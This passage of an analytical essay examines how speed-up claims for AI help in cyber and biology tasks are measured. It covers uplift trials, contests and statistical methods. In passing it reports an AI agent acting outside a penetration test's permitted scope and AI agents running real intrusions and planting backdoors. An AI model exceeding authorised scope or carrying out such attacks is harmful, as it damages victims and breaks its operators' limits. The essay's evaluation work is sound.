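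For participants who failed, dividing the eight hours they had by the agent's one hour gives a fair lower bound of eight on the ratio between their time and the agent's. But this ratio compares an agent working almost alone with people, some of whom had chatbots. It does not measure uplift, because RAND did not randomly assign a new group of novices to work with or without the agent. The newer models and the switch from chatbot to agent could each account for part of the improvement.

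RAND concludes that people without security expertise can now solve these challenges in under an hour if they can install Claude Code. This is plausible because the prompts were simple, but RAND's own researchers ran the agent. A novice might choose the wrong settings, stop a run too early or fail to notice a stuck process.

A new trial could test the conclusion with few participants, because large effects are easy to detect. If none of ten novices solved a hard challenge without AI and eight of ten solved it with the agent, a difference at least that large would have less than a 0.1% probability of occurring by chance.

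### Fixing the time instead of the task

Yu and colleagues avoided the problem of unfinished attempts by giving each participant eight hours on an identical test network and counting the security weaknesses each person demonstrated.

| Result after eight hours | Without AI | With AI | AI agent alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of valid findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Average score, weighted by severity | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
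| Found a weakness in the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Took at least one action outside the permitted scope | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |

The best measure depends on the claim. The agent alone scored higher than the average person with AI, but it never got beyond the outward-facing machines, while most of the people who worked with it did. The agent was run alone only once, so another run might have gone further. The highest individual score, 158, belonged to someone without AI.

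People with AI had 2.7 times as many findings, but this is not a speed ratio. People usually find the easiest weaknesses first, so doubling the number of findings may take much more than twice the time. A larger share of the extra findings were also minor. To calculate a speed ratio, the evaluator would also need to know when each finding occurred.

A real attacker has no permitted scope to respect, but a company could not accept a tester acting outside one. Any time that people saved by ignoring the rules should therefore not count towards a claim about legitimate testing.

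### NeuroGrid and teams that choose their own side

Contests have far more participants than trials, but they don't assign participants to groups at random. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 human-only teams in NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest that the company ran in November 2025. Teams chose whether to use AI, so the AI teams may have been more skilled or more motivated from the start.

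Hack The Box calculated the ratio of the AI teams' solve rate to that of other teams at different levels of the ranking. It also calculated how much faster the AI teams were among teams that solved a challenge.

| Teams included | Solve-rate ratio | Speed ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Top 25% | 2.84 | Not given |
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Top 5% | 1.69 | 4.1 |

The fall from 3.2 to 1.69 could mean that AI helps weaker teams more, but strong teams also have less room to improve. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, so AI could not have raised its score. The best AI team solved 32. Of the human teams that attempted a challenge, 54% solved none, and some of those may have been casual players who soon left. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the overall solve rate was 27% for AI teams and 16% for human teams, a ratio of only 1.7.

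The averaging method also affects the result. Hack The Box divided the AI teams' solve rate by the human teams' for each challenge and averaged the ratios. If 60% of AI teams and 40% of human teams solve one challenge, and 4% and 0.5% solve another, the ratios are 1.5 and 8, which average 4.75, whereas the ratio of the average solve rates is 1.6.

The speed ratios cover only teams that solved each challenge, so they have the same bias as any comparison of finishers. They also show a larger advantage among the strongest teams, while RAND's results show a larger one among novices. Neither study is enough to show which pattern is right.

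A later Hack The Box contest shows how strongly teams select themselves into using AI. Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, reports that 17 of the top 25 teams used AI agents, although only 54 teams in the whole contest had registered one. If strong teams are more likely to bring AI, a simple comparison of teams with and without it will credit AI with some of their skill. Over two years, the median time at which teams solved challenges also fell from 26 hours into the contest to 13.8 hours. AI may have contributed, but the challenges, the teams and their preparation had changed too.

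### Felt speed and measured speed

People's estimates of how much time AI saves them can be very wrong, as METR's research on software developers shows, though collecting them is much cheaper than running a trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 real tasks from projects they knew well. The researchers randomly assigned each task to either allow or prohibit AI use. The work took place between February and June 2025.

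| | Change in time with AI | Speed ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | 24% shorter | 1.32 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter | 1.25 |
| Result from the times of individual tasks | 19% longer | 0.84 |

The developers believed that AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. Economists and machine learning experts also wrongly expected a speedup, forecasting that AI would shorten task times by 39% and 38% respectively. The developers reported their own task times, but people can probably report how long they have just worked more accurately than they can estimate how long the same task would have taken under other conditions.

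This result is out of date as a measure of AI's effect, since the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

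METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. A participant in the first trial had also held back important or daunting tasks for this reason, according to their account in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*.

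An invented example shows how large the bias could be. A developer has eight tasks that each take 2 hours without AI and 1.8 with it, and two that each take 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial gives a speed ratio of 1.1, compared with 3.0 for all ten. Evaluators of cyber tasks can prevent this bias by choosing the tasks themselves, although participants may still drop out if they are randomly assigned to work without AI.

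Some developers did not finish the tasks for which they were not allowed to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. An evaluator of cyber tasks should expect both problems.

In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported a median speed-up of 3 times but a median increase in the value of their work of only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. METR suggests that people use AI for extra tasks that would not have been worth doing without it, such as building an elaborate dashboard. Even a tenfold speed-up on such a task saves little of the time people would otherwise have spent. METR staff, who knew about the earlier gap between felt and measured speed, reported the smallest gains in value.

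METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to work without AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), it randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them all eight hours of active time to make the same program run faster. The Fable 5 group reached the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed ratio of 1.8.

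The same design would suit cyber tasks, with an older model as the control, but it would measure only what the newer model adds. If people with the older model were already 3 times as fast as people without AI, a further 1.8-fold speedup from the newer model would make them about 5.4 times as fast as people without AI. Multiplying the ratios this way is valid only if both came from similar people doing similar work.

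## Measuring speed in biology

A cyber trial can fit into a working day because computers respond within seconds, but laboratory work often takes longer because cells take time to grow and a mistake may not show for days. People also need hands-on practice in addition to good instructions. Evaluators cannot run the most dangerous tasks, so they can only measure how long people take on harmless substitutes.

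*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, defines uplift partly as doing complex research tasks "more rapidly". Most published trials in biology measured success or accuracy instead, so working out what they imply about speed takes some care.

### Where the time goes

Evaluators should record planning, hands-on work, waiting and repeats after failure separately. The expected elapsed time is then

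total = P + (H + W) + D × (1 − p) / p

P is the planning time, and H and W are the hands-on and waiting times in a successful batch. D is the time from the start of a failed batch until somebody notices the failure, and p is the chance that a batch succeeds.

Suppose planning takes 5 days, and each batch takes 3 days of hands-on work and 12 days of waiting. One batch in three succeeds, and failures show only at the end. The team can expect two failed batches before a good one, so the project takes 5 + 15 + 2 × 15 = 50 days. AI could change this in several ways:

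| What AI changes | Expected time | Speed ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning takes 1 day instead of 5 | 46 days | 1.09 |
| Hands-on work takes half as long | 45.5 days | 1.10 |
| Half of batches succeed instead of a third | 35 days | 1.43 |
| The team notices failures after 5 days | 30 days | 1.67 |
| Planning takes 1 day, but only a quarter of batches succeed | 61 days | 0.82 |

Preventing a failed batch or noticing the failure early saves much more time than speeding up a step. In the last row, AI makes planning five times as fast, but its slightly worse advice slows the project down.

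The ratio for labour is different because nobody works during the waiting periods. The 50 days include 14 days of work. Raising the success rate to one half cuts the work to 11 days, a ratio of 1.27.

The baseline also depends on how many batches people may run at once. If a group has enough people to start three together, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%, and the expected time falls to 26 days even without AI. An evaluator therefore has to set the same limit on parallel batches for both groups, and log when each batch started, when it failed and when somebody noticed the failure.

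A small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory shows the effect of failures. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ten novices attempted a harmless three-day task, five with the internet alone and five with both the internet and ChatGPT o1. One person without AI and three with it succeeded on the first attempt. Most failures came on day two.

If each failed attempt ended on the day it went wrong, the group without AI spent 10 days and had one success, while the AI group spent 13 days and had three, or 4.3 days per success. The group without AI therefore spent 2.3 times as many days per success, although everyone who succeeded took three days. Some participants complained that o1's long answers slowed them down.

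With ten people, a gap at least this large in AI's favour would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. Specialists also helped participants who got stuck, which probably made the task easier for both groups.

### Active Site's wet-lab trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI help in a physical laboratory. The trial ran at Active Site, a non-profit, for eight weeks from June to August 2025. The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. The trial randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone had four hours of AI training first.

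Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no written procedures, and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The five tasks represented the work involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Graders did not know which group had produced each sample.

The designers used unrelated, low-risk materials in the five tasks, so that finishing all of them would not amount to a real project. This made the trial safe, but it also means that the sum of the task times does not measure the time for the whole workflow. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

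| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio of success rates | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

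The last row was the main result, and it rests on nine people, five without AI and four with it. Its interval includes both a large benefit and a large harm. Hong and colleagues also pooled the five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models of mid-2025 seem likely to give novices a modest benefit and unlikely to give them a very large one.

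The trial had so few finishers because the planners misjudged the human baseline. They had assumed that 18.8% of people would finish the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. Other people's guesses were also too high, as Parry, Williams and colleagues found in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They surveyed 77 people before the results came out:

| | Without AI | With AI |
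| --- | --- | --- |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster (someone with a strong forecasting record) | 8% | 16% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' estimate of the novice baseline was more than four times too high, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work was at first. An evaluator who relied on specialists' estimates instead of recruiting a control group of novices could have got a very wrong baseline.

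### What the trial found about time

The clearest time result is for growing cells. The median participant with AI succeeded after 31 days, compared with 45 days without AI, a ratio of 1.45. Hong and colleagues also calculated the average time up to a cut-off of about 53 days, which includes people who never succeeded. This average was 33.3 days with AI and 39.3 days without, a ratio of 1.18. The difference of 6.0 days has a 95% interval from 1.0 to 11.1 days.

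Six calendar days is about four sessions, or 17 hours of laboratory access. Participants could work on several tasks in parallel and choose which to do first, so those hours were not all spent growing cells. Hong and colleagues therefore treat the times as a rough measure of overall efficiency.

People with AI needed a median of 3 attempts to succeed, compared with 4 for people without it. AI cannot have made the cells divide faster, so avoiding failed batches may explain much of the time saved. The pattern was similar for measuring liquids, where people with AI needed a median of 5 attempts and 2.0 days, compared with 8 attempts and 3.1 days without it. But the comparison of average times for that task was inconclusive, and too few people finished the three remaining tasks to give a median. The time comparisons were exploratory, so I would not put much weight on any one of them.

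In the DNA task, the measured speed-up depended on which step ended the timing. People with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than people without it, but the two groups asked for the correct materials at about the same rate, because the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents. Timing only to the first request would have shown a speed-up even though people with AI were no closer to finishing.

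The AI group compared better with the other group on partial progress than on completed tasks. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. With more time, the AI group might have turned that lead into more completed tasks, or the same late steps might have stopped both groups.

A trial like this is slow and expensive to repeat. This one cost $1.9 million, or about $84 per hour of participant attendance, according to a co-author's account (METR, 2026). Four new frontier models came out while it was running. The result is a good baseline for novices without AI, but an outdated estimate of what AI adds.

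### Novices at a computer

AI helped novices far more in a study that involved no laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks. Time limits ranged from 90 minutes for a single question to 13 hours for the longest task. Novices without AI could search the web, and those with it could use several models from mid-2025.

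The headline result, that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio. It compares the odds of a right answer, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly 3.4 times, and neither ratio measures speed.

The computer study was only partly a randomised trial, although *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on it and Active Site's study, calls both randomised trials. Ten people without science degrees did the shorter questions, alternating between working with and without AI. According to the published allocation, they made nearly 400 of the roughly 450 attempts. This is a reasonable crossover design, but the results depend heavily on those ten people.

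The study collected data that could support a speed ratio. Participants submitted their best guess every 30 minutes, so an evaluator could find when the AI group reached the final score of the group without AI. On most task sets, scores with AI rose over time while scores without it hardly changed. Total working time is harder to interpret because participants could stop once they felt they were making no progress.

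### How both results can be right

The computer study mostly tested knowledge and planning, and planning may be a small part of a laboratory project. In the 50-day example, planning five times as fast saved only 4 days. Better knowledge should also raise the chance that a batch succeeds, but it can't replace skill in handling cells without contaminating them or noticing when they look unhealthy. Both groups in Active Site's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, which suggests that they needed to watch somebody do the work.

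Another possible explanation is that AI helps most when people cannot find the right source themselves. In the computer study, Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key scientific paper for the longest task, and the advantage of AI disappeared, with average scores of 0.53 with AI and 0.58 without. Active Site's participants had eight weeks to find the sources they needed. But people without AI in the computer study made little progress even with hours to search, so extra time alone may not explain the difference between the studies.

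The two studies also disagree less than it appears. One found a 3.4-fold rise in accuracy and the other a 1.4-fold rise in task success, which are different measures, and the rise in task success could be as high as 2.6-fold. The choice of models probably doesn't explain the difference in results, because both studies used models from about the same period.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

One of the eight task sets was the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which has questions about fixing problems in laboratory work with viruses. Developers often cite it because it has a human baseline from specialists. METR reports that OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialties.

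In the expert baseline that Zhang and colleagues describe, experts saw each question for the first time and had 15 to 30 minutes to answer it. They could use any resource except AI models and colleagues. Each question listed 4 to 10 statements, and the experts had to pick out every true one.

The experts' average score was only 22%, but they could still have judged most of the statements correctly. Someone who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time would get all six statements in a question right only about 26% of the time.

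Novices with AI scored 28%, better than the experts, but they had up to 90 minutes for each question, three to six times as long as the experts had. The comparison would be fairer if both groups had the same time limit, or if a curve showed how the experts' scores rose with time.

The 15 to 30 minutes is a limit rather than a measured time, so it cannot be used as the human time in a speed ratio. If a model answers in one minute, dividing 30 by 1 gives a ratio of 30, but this does not compare the same work, because most of the experts' answers did not meet the standard for success.

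Accuracy could still matter more than speed. Suppose a laboratory has a fault, each suggested fix takes a 10-day batch to test, and every suggestion has the same chance of working. If that chance is 22%, the laboratory can expect to spend 45 days finding a fix. *Section 2*, a summary of the risk evaluations for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model a VCT score of 57%. If 57% of suggestions worked, the expected time would fall to under 18 days, and the 29 minutes saved on each answer would hardly matter. Nobody has shown that VCT scores predict how often suggested fixes work on real faults, and the only way to find out is to time people fixing them.

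Epoch AI notes that models quickly approached perfect scores on most public sets of biology questions, so those sets now have the same limitation as the cyber tasks that models always solve.

### Developers' planning trials

AI developers have also run trials in which people write plans without doing laboratory work. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that each group had 8 to 10 people and that the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against detailed criteria.

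The institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it covered, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Hong and colleagues cite a 2024 OpenAI study, so the list presumably omits older work. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials found notable uplift, which contributed to the stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes further trials that the company ran in 2026, one on virology procedures and another on a catastrophic scenario. In the virology trial, plans by people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people using the older Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Section 2*. Average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for Mythos Preview working as an agent.

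Those scores do not give a speed ratio, because everyone worked to a time limit and the graders judged the result. A plan with four critical failures would presumably not work, so there is no finished job to time. Developers could get a speed ratio, though only for planning, by saving each participant's draft every few hours, having graders score the drafts without knowing who wrote them, and comparing the groups' progress as in the computer study.

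*Claude Mythos Preview*, another summary of the same system card, has the closest thing to a speed claim in this material. It reports that the model gives specific information that "saves experts time". Specialists who tested the model gave its uplift a median rating of 2 out of 4. These ratings are impressions, and the software developers in METR's study badly misjudged how much time AI had saved them.

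Anthropic has since judged that Claude Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Testing that claim would require a trial with specialists. In its account of the Active Site trial, METR recommends piloting expert studies now, but warns that experts are harder to recruit and that success in new research is harder to define.

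## Calculating, wording and checking a speed claim

Once evaluators have comparable human and AI times for several tasks, they have to average the speed ratios, estimate the uncertainty and word the result. A mistake at any of these steps can make the speed claim misleading even if the measurements are sound.

### Averaging over tasks

Suppose a study has four tasks:

| Task | Person | AI system | Speed ratio |
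| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 hour | 2 hours | 0.5 |
| B | 2 hours | 1 hour | 2 |
| C | 4 hours | 0.5 hours | 8 |
| D | 16 hours | 0.5 hours | 32 |

The arithmetic mean of the four ratios is 10.6, mostly because of task D. It also depends on which time is the numerator. Dividing the AI's times by the person's gives 2, 0.5, 0.125 and 0.031, with a mean of 0.66, which suggests that the AI is only 1.5 times as fast. The geometric mean, the fourth root of 0.5 × 2 × 8 × 32, is 4, and it gives the same speedup whichever time is the numerator.

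Evaluators can also divide the person's total of 23 hours by the AI's total of 4 hours, which gives 5.8. This ratio gives more weight to long tasks, while the geometric mean counts every task equally. If the same four speed ratios were assigned to the tasks in reverse order, the AI would need 32 hours for task D and about 34 hours in all. The geometric mean would still be 4, but the ratio of the totals would be 0.67, meaning the AI would be slower overall.

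*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) constructs a similar case in which AI makes the typical task 10.5% longer but cuts total hours by 10.4%. Lijo recommends the ratio of totals because managers want to know how many hours they save. The ratio of totals is also right for a claim about a whole attack, if the tasks appear in roughly the same proportions as in the attack. Few task sets meet that condition, so evaluators should usually report the geometric mean as well.

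### Uncertainty from the tasks

The four ratios differ so much that their average is very uncertain. Evaluators can calculate an interval for the geometric mean by counting in doublings. The ratios are −1, 1, 3 and 5 doublings, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2.58. The 95% interval is

mean ± t × s / √n = 2 ± 3.18 × 2.58 / √4 = 2 ± 4.1 doublings

Here s is the standard deviation, n is the number of tasks, and t is 3.18 for a sample of four. Converted back to ratios, the interval runs from about 0.2 to 69, so these four tasks cannot establish that the AI is faster at all. Thirty tasks with the same spread would give an interval from about 2 to 8.

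Many evaluators instead use resampling, also called bootstrapping. A computer draws tasks at random from the study's list, putting each one back after drawing it, until it has as many as the study had. Some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. The computer recalculates the average and repeats the process a few thousand times. The interval is the range containing the middle 95% of these averages.

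Resampling must keep all the attempts at a task together, as in *The Organization of Inference* (2026), a study of AI workflows under token limits, because ten attempts at one task are not ten independent pieces of evidence about tasks in general. Closely related tasks should stay together too. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* resamples METR's tasks by family, so several versions of one exercise count as a group.

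Resampling cannot make up for having too few tasks. The four tasks above give 256 equally likely draws, and the middle 95% of their geometric means run from 1 to 16. That range is much narrower than 0.2 to 69 because no draw can include a task unlike the original four.

### Uncertainty from the people

The participants are also a sample. If the same three people attempt every task and all happen to be slow, every ratio is too high by a similar factor. Resampling only the tasks would not reveal this, so evaluators need to resample people too, keeping each person's attempts together.

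Lijo simulated a study in which 16 workers each did 15 tasks and AI helped some workers more than others. The table shows how often three kinds of 95% interval contained the true effect.

| Method | 16 workers | 60 workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resampling tasks only | 88% | 89% |
| Resampling workers with all their tasks | 91% | 94% |
| Leaving out one worker at a time (jackknife) | 95% | 95% |

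Adding workers barely improved the first method, because it does not account for differences between workers. The jackknife, which recalculates the result leaving out one worker at a time, is the safest of the three for the small groups usual in cyber studies.

When each person attempts only some of the tasks, a resample may contain a task that none of the drawn people attempted. A multilevel model avoids this problem by estimating the variation between tasks and between people at the same time. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), by British, European and Australian government bodies, used such models to estimate the uncertainty in AI cyber scores.

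A borderline result can be statistically significant under one method and not under another. In *The Organization of Inference*, the resampling interval for one comparison ran from −0.158 to −0.008, which excludes zero, but another standard test gave a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Evaluators should therefore choose the method before they see the data.

### Sensitivity tables

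A sensitivity table shows how the result changes when the evaluator makes a different reasonable choice. Lijo's re-analysis of METR's first trial with software developers provides an example. All four rows use the same 246 tasks.

| Calculation | Change in time with AI | 95% interval | Speed ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geometric mean, adjusted for forecasts | 19% longer | 0.2% shorter to 42% longer | 0.84 |
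| Ratio of totals, adjusted for forecasts | 24% longer | 0.4% to 53% longer | 0.81 |
| Geometric mean, unadjusted | 23% longer | 0.8% to 50% longer | 0.81 |
| Ratio of totals, unadjusted | 34% longer | 9% to 64% longer | 0.75 |

The adjustment corrects for a chance imbalance in the random assignment. The developers had forecast an average of 116 minutes for the tasks done with AI and 106 for the others. The adjusted rows are therefore more believable, but 19% and 24% are both fair answers to slightly different questions.

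The intervals also depend on the method. METR's interval for the 19% increase in time ran from 2% to 39%, which excludes zero, while Lijo's jackknife interval just includes zero. The table supports the claim that AI probably slowed these developers down, but not a precise estimate of how much.

METR's data also cannot show what share of tasks AI helped with, because nobody did the same task both with and without it. Lijo calculates that the share could be anything from 3% to 82%. An evaluator whose study has a similar design shouldn't write that AI "sped up most tasks", even if the average ratio is well above 1.

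In a cyber study, one row might leave out tasks with estimated human times, another might use a different rule for people who gave up, and a third might assume that checking the AI's output takes twice as long. Each row should change only one choice, so that readers can see which matters most. A final row can combine the choices that give the lowest ratio. If that ratio is still above 3, "at least three times as fast" is a much safer claim than the central estimate.

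### Speed at the cost of errors

If the AI-assisted work contains more errors than the unaided work, evaluators need to report those beside the ratio. Lijo suggests calculating the cost at which an extra error cancels out the time saved:

break-even cost = time saved per task / extra errors per task

Lijo applies this to an experiment in which management consultants did a task chosen because AI handled it badly. Those without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and some guidance on using it took 26.2 minutes, but only 60.0% were right. They were 1.4 times as fast, saving 11.5 minutes per task, but made 0.245 more errors per task. The break-even time for correcting an error is therefore 11.5 / 0.245, or 47 minutes, above which using AI took more time overall.

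An error that alerts the victim's security team could set an intruder back far more than 47 minutes, because it might end the attack. The extra speed would be worth having if the error were only a false lead that takes five minutes to rule out.

### A template for the claim

One sentence can carry most of what a reader needs:

> On *task set*, *AI system* with *budget and human help* was *ratio* times as fast as *people*, measured by *clock* (*type of average*, 95% interval *low* to *high*), counting a task as finished when *success test*.

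With invented figures, the result could read:

> On 30 unpublished network-attack tasks, an AI agent with one human supervisor was 4 times as fast as 12 working security testers, measured by elapsed time per success (geometric mean, 95% interval 2 to 8). The agent had a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. A task counted as finished when an automatic check accepted the result.

A second sentence should state each side's success rate and whether the human times are measurements or estimates. The sentence is long, but a headline writer who shortens it will at least have the conditions.

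A speed claim should specify which tasks its ratio covers, because the number completed depends on the test for success. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, recommends separating the tasks that a system attempted, completed technically, completed within the rules, and completed according to an outside check. For example, an agent could complete 20 tasks technically but only 12 within the rules.

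"Times as fast" is clearer than a percentage, because readers can easily confuse a percentage increase in speed with a percentage reduction in time. For a speed ratio R, the increase in speed is (R − 1) × 100% and the reduction in time is (1 − 1/R) × 100%. A ratio of 4 is therefore both "300% faster" and "75% less time".

The choice of which steps to time can matter even more than the percentage. OpenAI announced that AI models could do the tasks in GDPval, its collection of professional work, roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure counts only the time the model runs. An expert took 404 minutes per task on average, GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes to produce a draft, and reviewing a draft took 109 minutes. Lijo calculates that the whole process would be 3.6 times as fast as the expert if no draft needed fixing, but only 1.1 times as fast if an expert had to redo the 61% of drafts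 that were not rated better than expert work.

### What reporting standards require

Published reports often lack the details in the template. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for AI models that interpret images. Only 49 included a human baseline, and only one of those mentioned a time limit for the participants.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* has 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological ability, which its authors developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, academia, AI companies and elsewhere. The criteria cover six subjects: the threat, the construction and grading of the test, the methods for drawing out the model's full ability, the model's results, the baseline, and the interpretation. A report scores 1, 0.5 or 0 on each criterion. These are the requirements for a human baseline:

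| Subject | For half credit | Also needed for full credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | Their number and qualifications | How the evaluator recruited them |
| Results | Suitable summary statistics | A margin of error, reasons for the choice of statistics, and any important differences from the AI's test |
| Conditions | The time limit and the resources people could use | How the evaluator motivated people, and how long they spent on a typical question |

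The model report itself has to include all of this. A developer earns no credit for a baseline that readers can find only in the original benchmark paper. If there is no human baseline, the developer has to explain why and provide another comparison, such as a threshold set by an expert panel.

For the AI, STREAM calls for reporting the exact model version, the active safeguards, the computing limits, the number of runs and a margin of error. Some of this takes little space to report. For example, the baseline cyber tests in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* used ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens and two named software tools.

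For human baselines, STREAM relies heavily on a 2025 checklist by Wei and colleagues. Among the recommendations that it takes from that work, evaluators should:

- calculate beforehand how many participants they need;
- watch for bias in recruitment, and define the group behind a phrase such as "above human average";
- give participants good incentives and, where possible, the time and conditions that a real attacker would have;
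- report human and AI results with comparable statistics and margins of error;
- disclose whether people took a shorter or otherwise modified version of the test.

These rules mostly serve tests that measure accuracy. A report could meet all 28 of STREAM's criteria without giving the AI's running time, so a speed claim also needs to state when both clocks start and stop, how unfinished attempts were handled, and how much time humans spent supporting the AI. STREAM also cautions that it is not sufficient for uplift studies. A high score shows that a report is open about its methods, which may still be poor.

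*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, which was then a new standard. All three included several of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none of the reports.

### When the tasks must stay secret

Evaluators may have to keep tasks secret because the details could help an attacker, or because future models might train on the answers. STREAM's solution is for the developer to publish an example task with the sensitive parts blacked out, give the missing details to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in its own report. The developer should also say whether the example is typical in difficulty.

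To check a speed claim, the independent body would need the task descriptions and the start and end times of every attempt, including failures. It could then recalculate the ratio and confirm it in its statement, along with the number of tasks and the rules for dropping tasks. Readers would learn much less from a statement that it had only "reviewed" the study.

Evaluators can usually publish some details of secret tasks without risk, such as their broad types and how many fall in each range of human completion times. They should group the results, because a separate time for each named step might show an attacker where AI helps most. They can also run a small public set of harmless tasks with the same people, model and rules. Other researchers could repeat the public tests, and a large difference between the ratios for the public and secret tasks would need an explanation.

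An evaluator can publish a cryptographic hash of the task list before the study. The hash is a short code calculated from the file, and almost any change to the file changes the code. The independent body can later check the list against the hash to show that nobody changed it. The list should include some random text so that outsiders can't use the hash to test guesses about its contents.

### "1600% faster"

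Unit 42, the threat research group at Palo Alto Networks, published several speed claims in 2026. The company sells defences against AI-driven attacks, which gives it a reason to emphasise speed, but its researchers also see real intrusions that few outsiders can study.

In early December, The Jerusalem Post reported that AI-led attacks were 1600% faster than people could manage. The figure comes from the November report by Dekel and Fakterman, which gives gaps between commands of 23.9 and 1.4 seconds. Faisal (2026), in *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed*, explains that 23.9 seconds was the median with a human in control and 1.4 seconds was the median after the AI agent took over. The ratio is 17 to 1, so "1600% faster" is correct for the median gap.

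The newspaper's other figure, 800 commands in 140 minutes, gives an average of one every 10.5 seconds. That average is compatible with a median of 1.4 seconds if half the gaps were very short and the rest averaged about 20 seconds.

The lower ratio of 2.3 (23.9 divided by 10.5) compares a human median with an AI average. People also stop to think, so their average gap was probably well above their median too. The agent may also have issued more than 800 commands, because the 800 include only unique ones. The ratio of average rates is therefore unknown, but probably higher than 2.3.

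None of these figures measures how long a task took to complete. In one campaign, an agent tried five methods in turn after earlier attempts had failed. If an agent needs five times as many commands as a person to get the same result, a 17-fold advantage in command rate becomes a 3.4-fold advantage in time. The 140 active minutes were also spread over two days, so the victim had much longer to notice the intrusion than the headline suggests.

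Faisal describes another campaign in which an agent placed backdoors in more than 40 locations in 26 minutes. This is closer to what a speed claim needs because it gives a measured time for a recognisable task, but nobody has published a human time for the same task.

The November data do support a narrower claim, that in campaigns Unit 42 tracked from July to September 2026, the median gap between commands was 17 times as long with a person in control as with an AI agent. The human figure here was at least measured. Defenders can look for rapid bursts of commands as a sign that an agent is at work.

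### Ten hours against two weeks

In their September report, Cruz and colleagues compared the intrusion of less than 10 hours with the work of several red teams, testers who imitate attackers. They mentioned no timed exercise, past jobs or survey behind their estimate of around two weeks, and the ratio depends heavily on what it means:

| Meaning of "two weeks" | Human time | Ratio to 10 hours |
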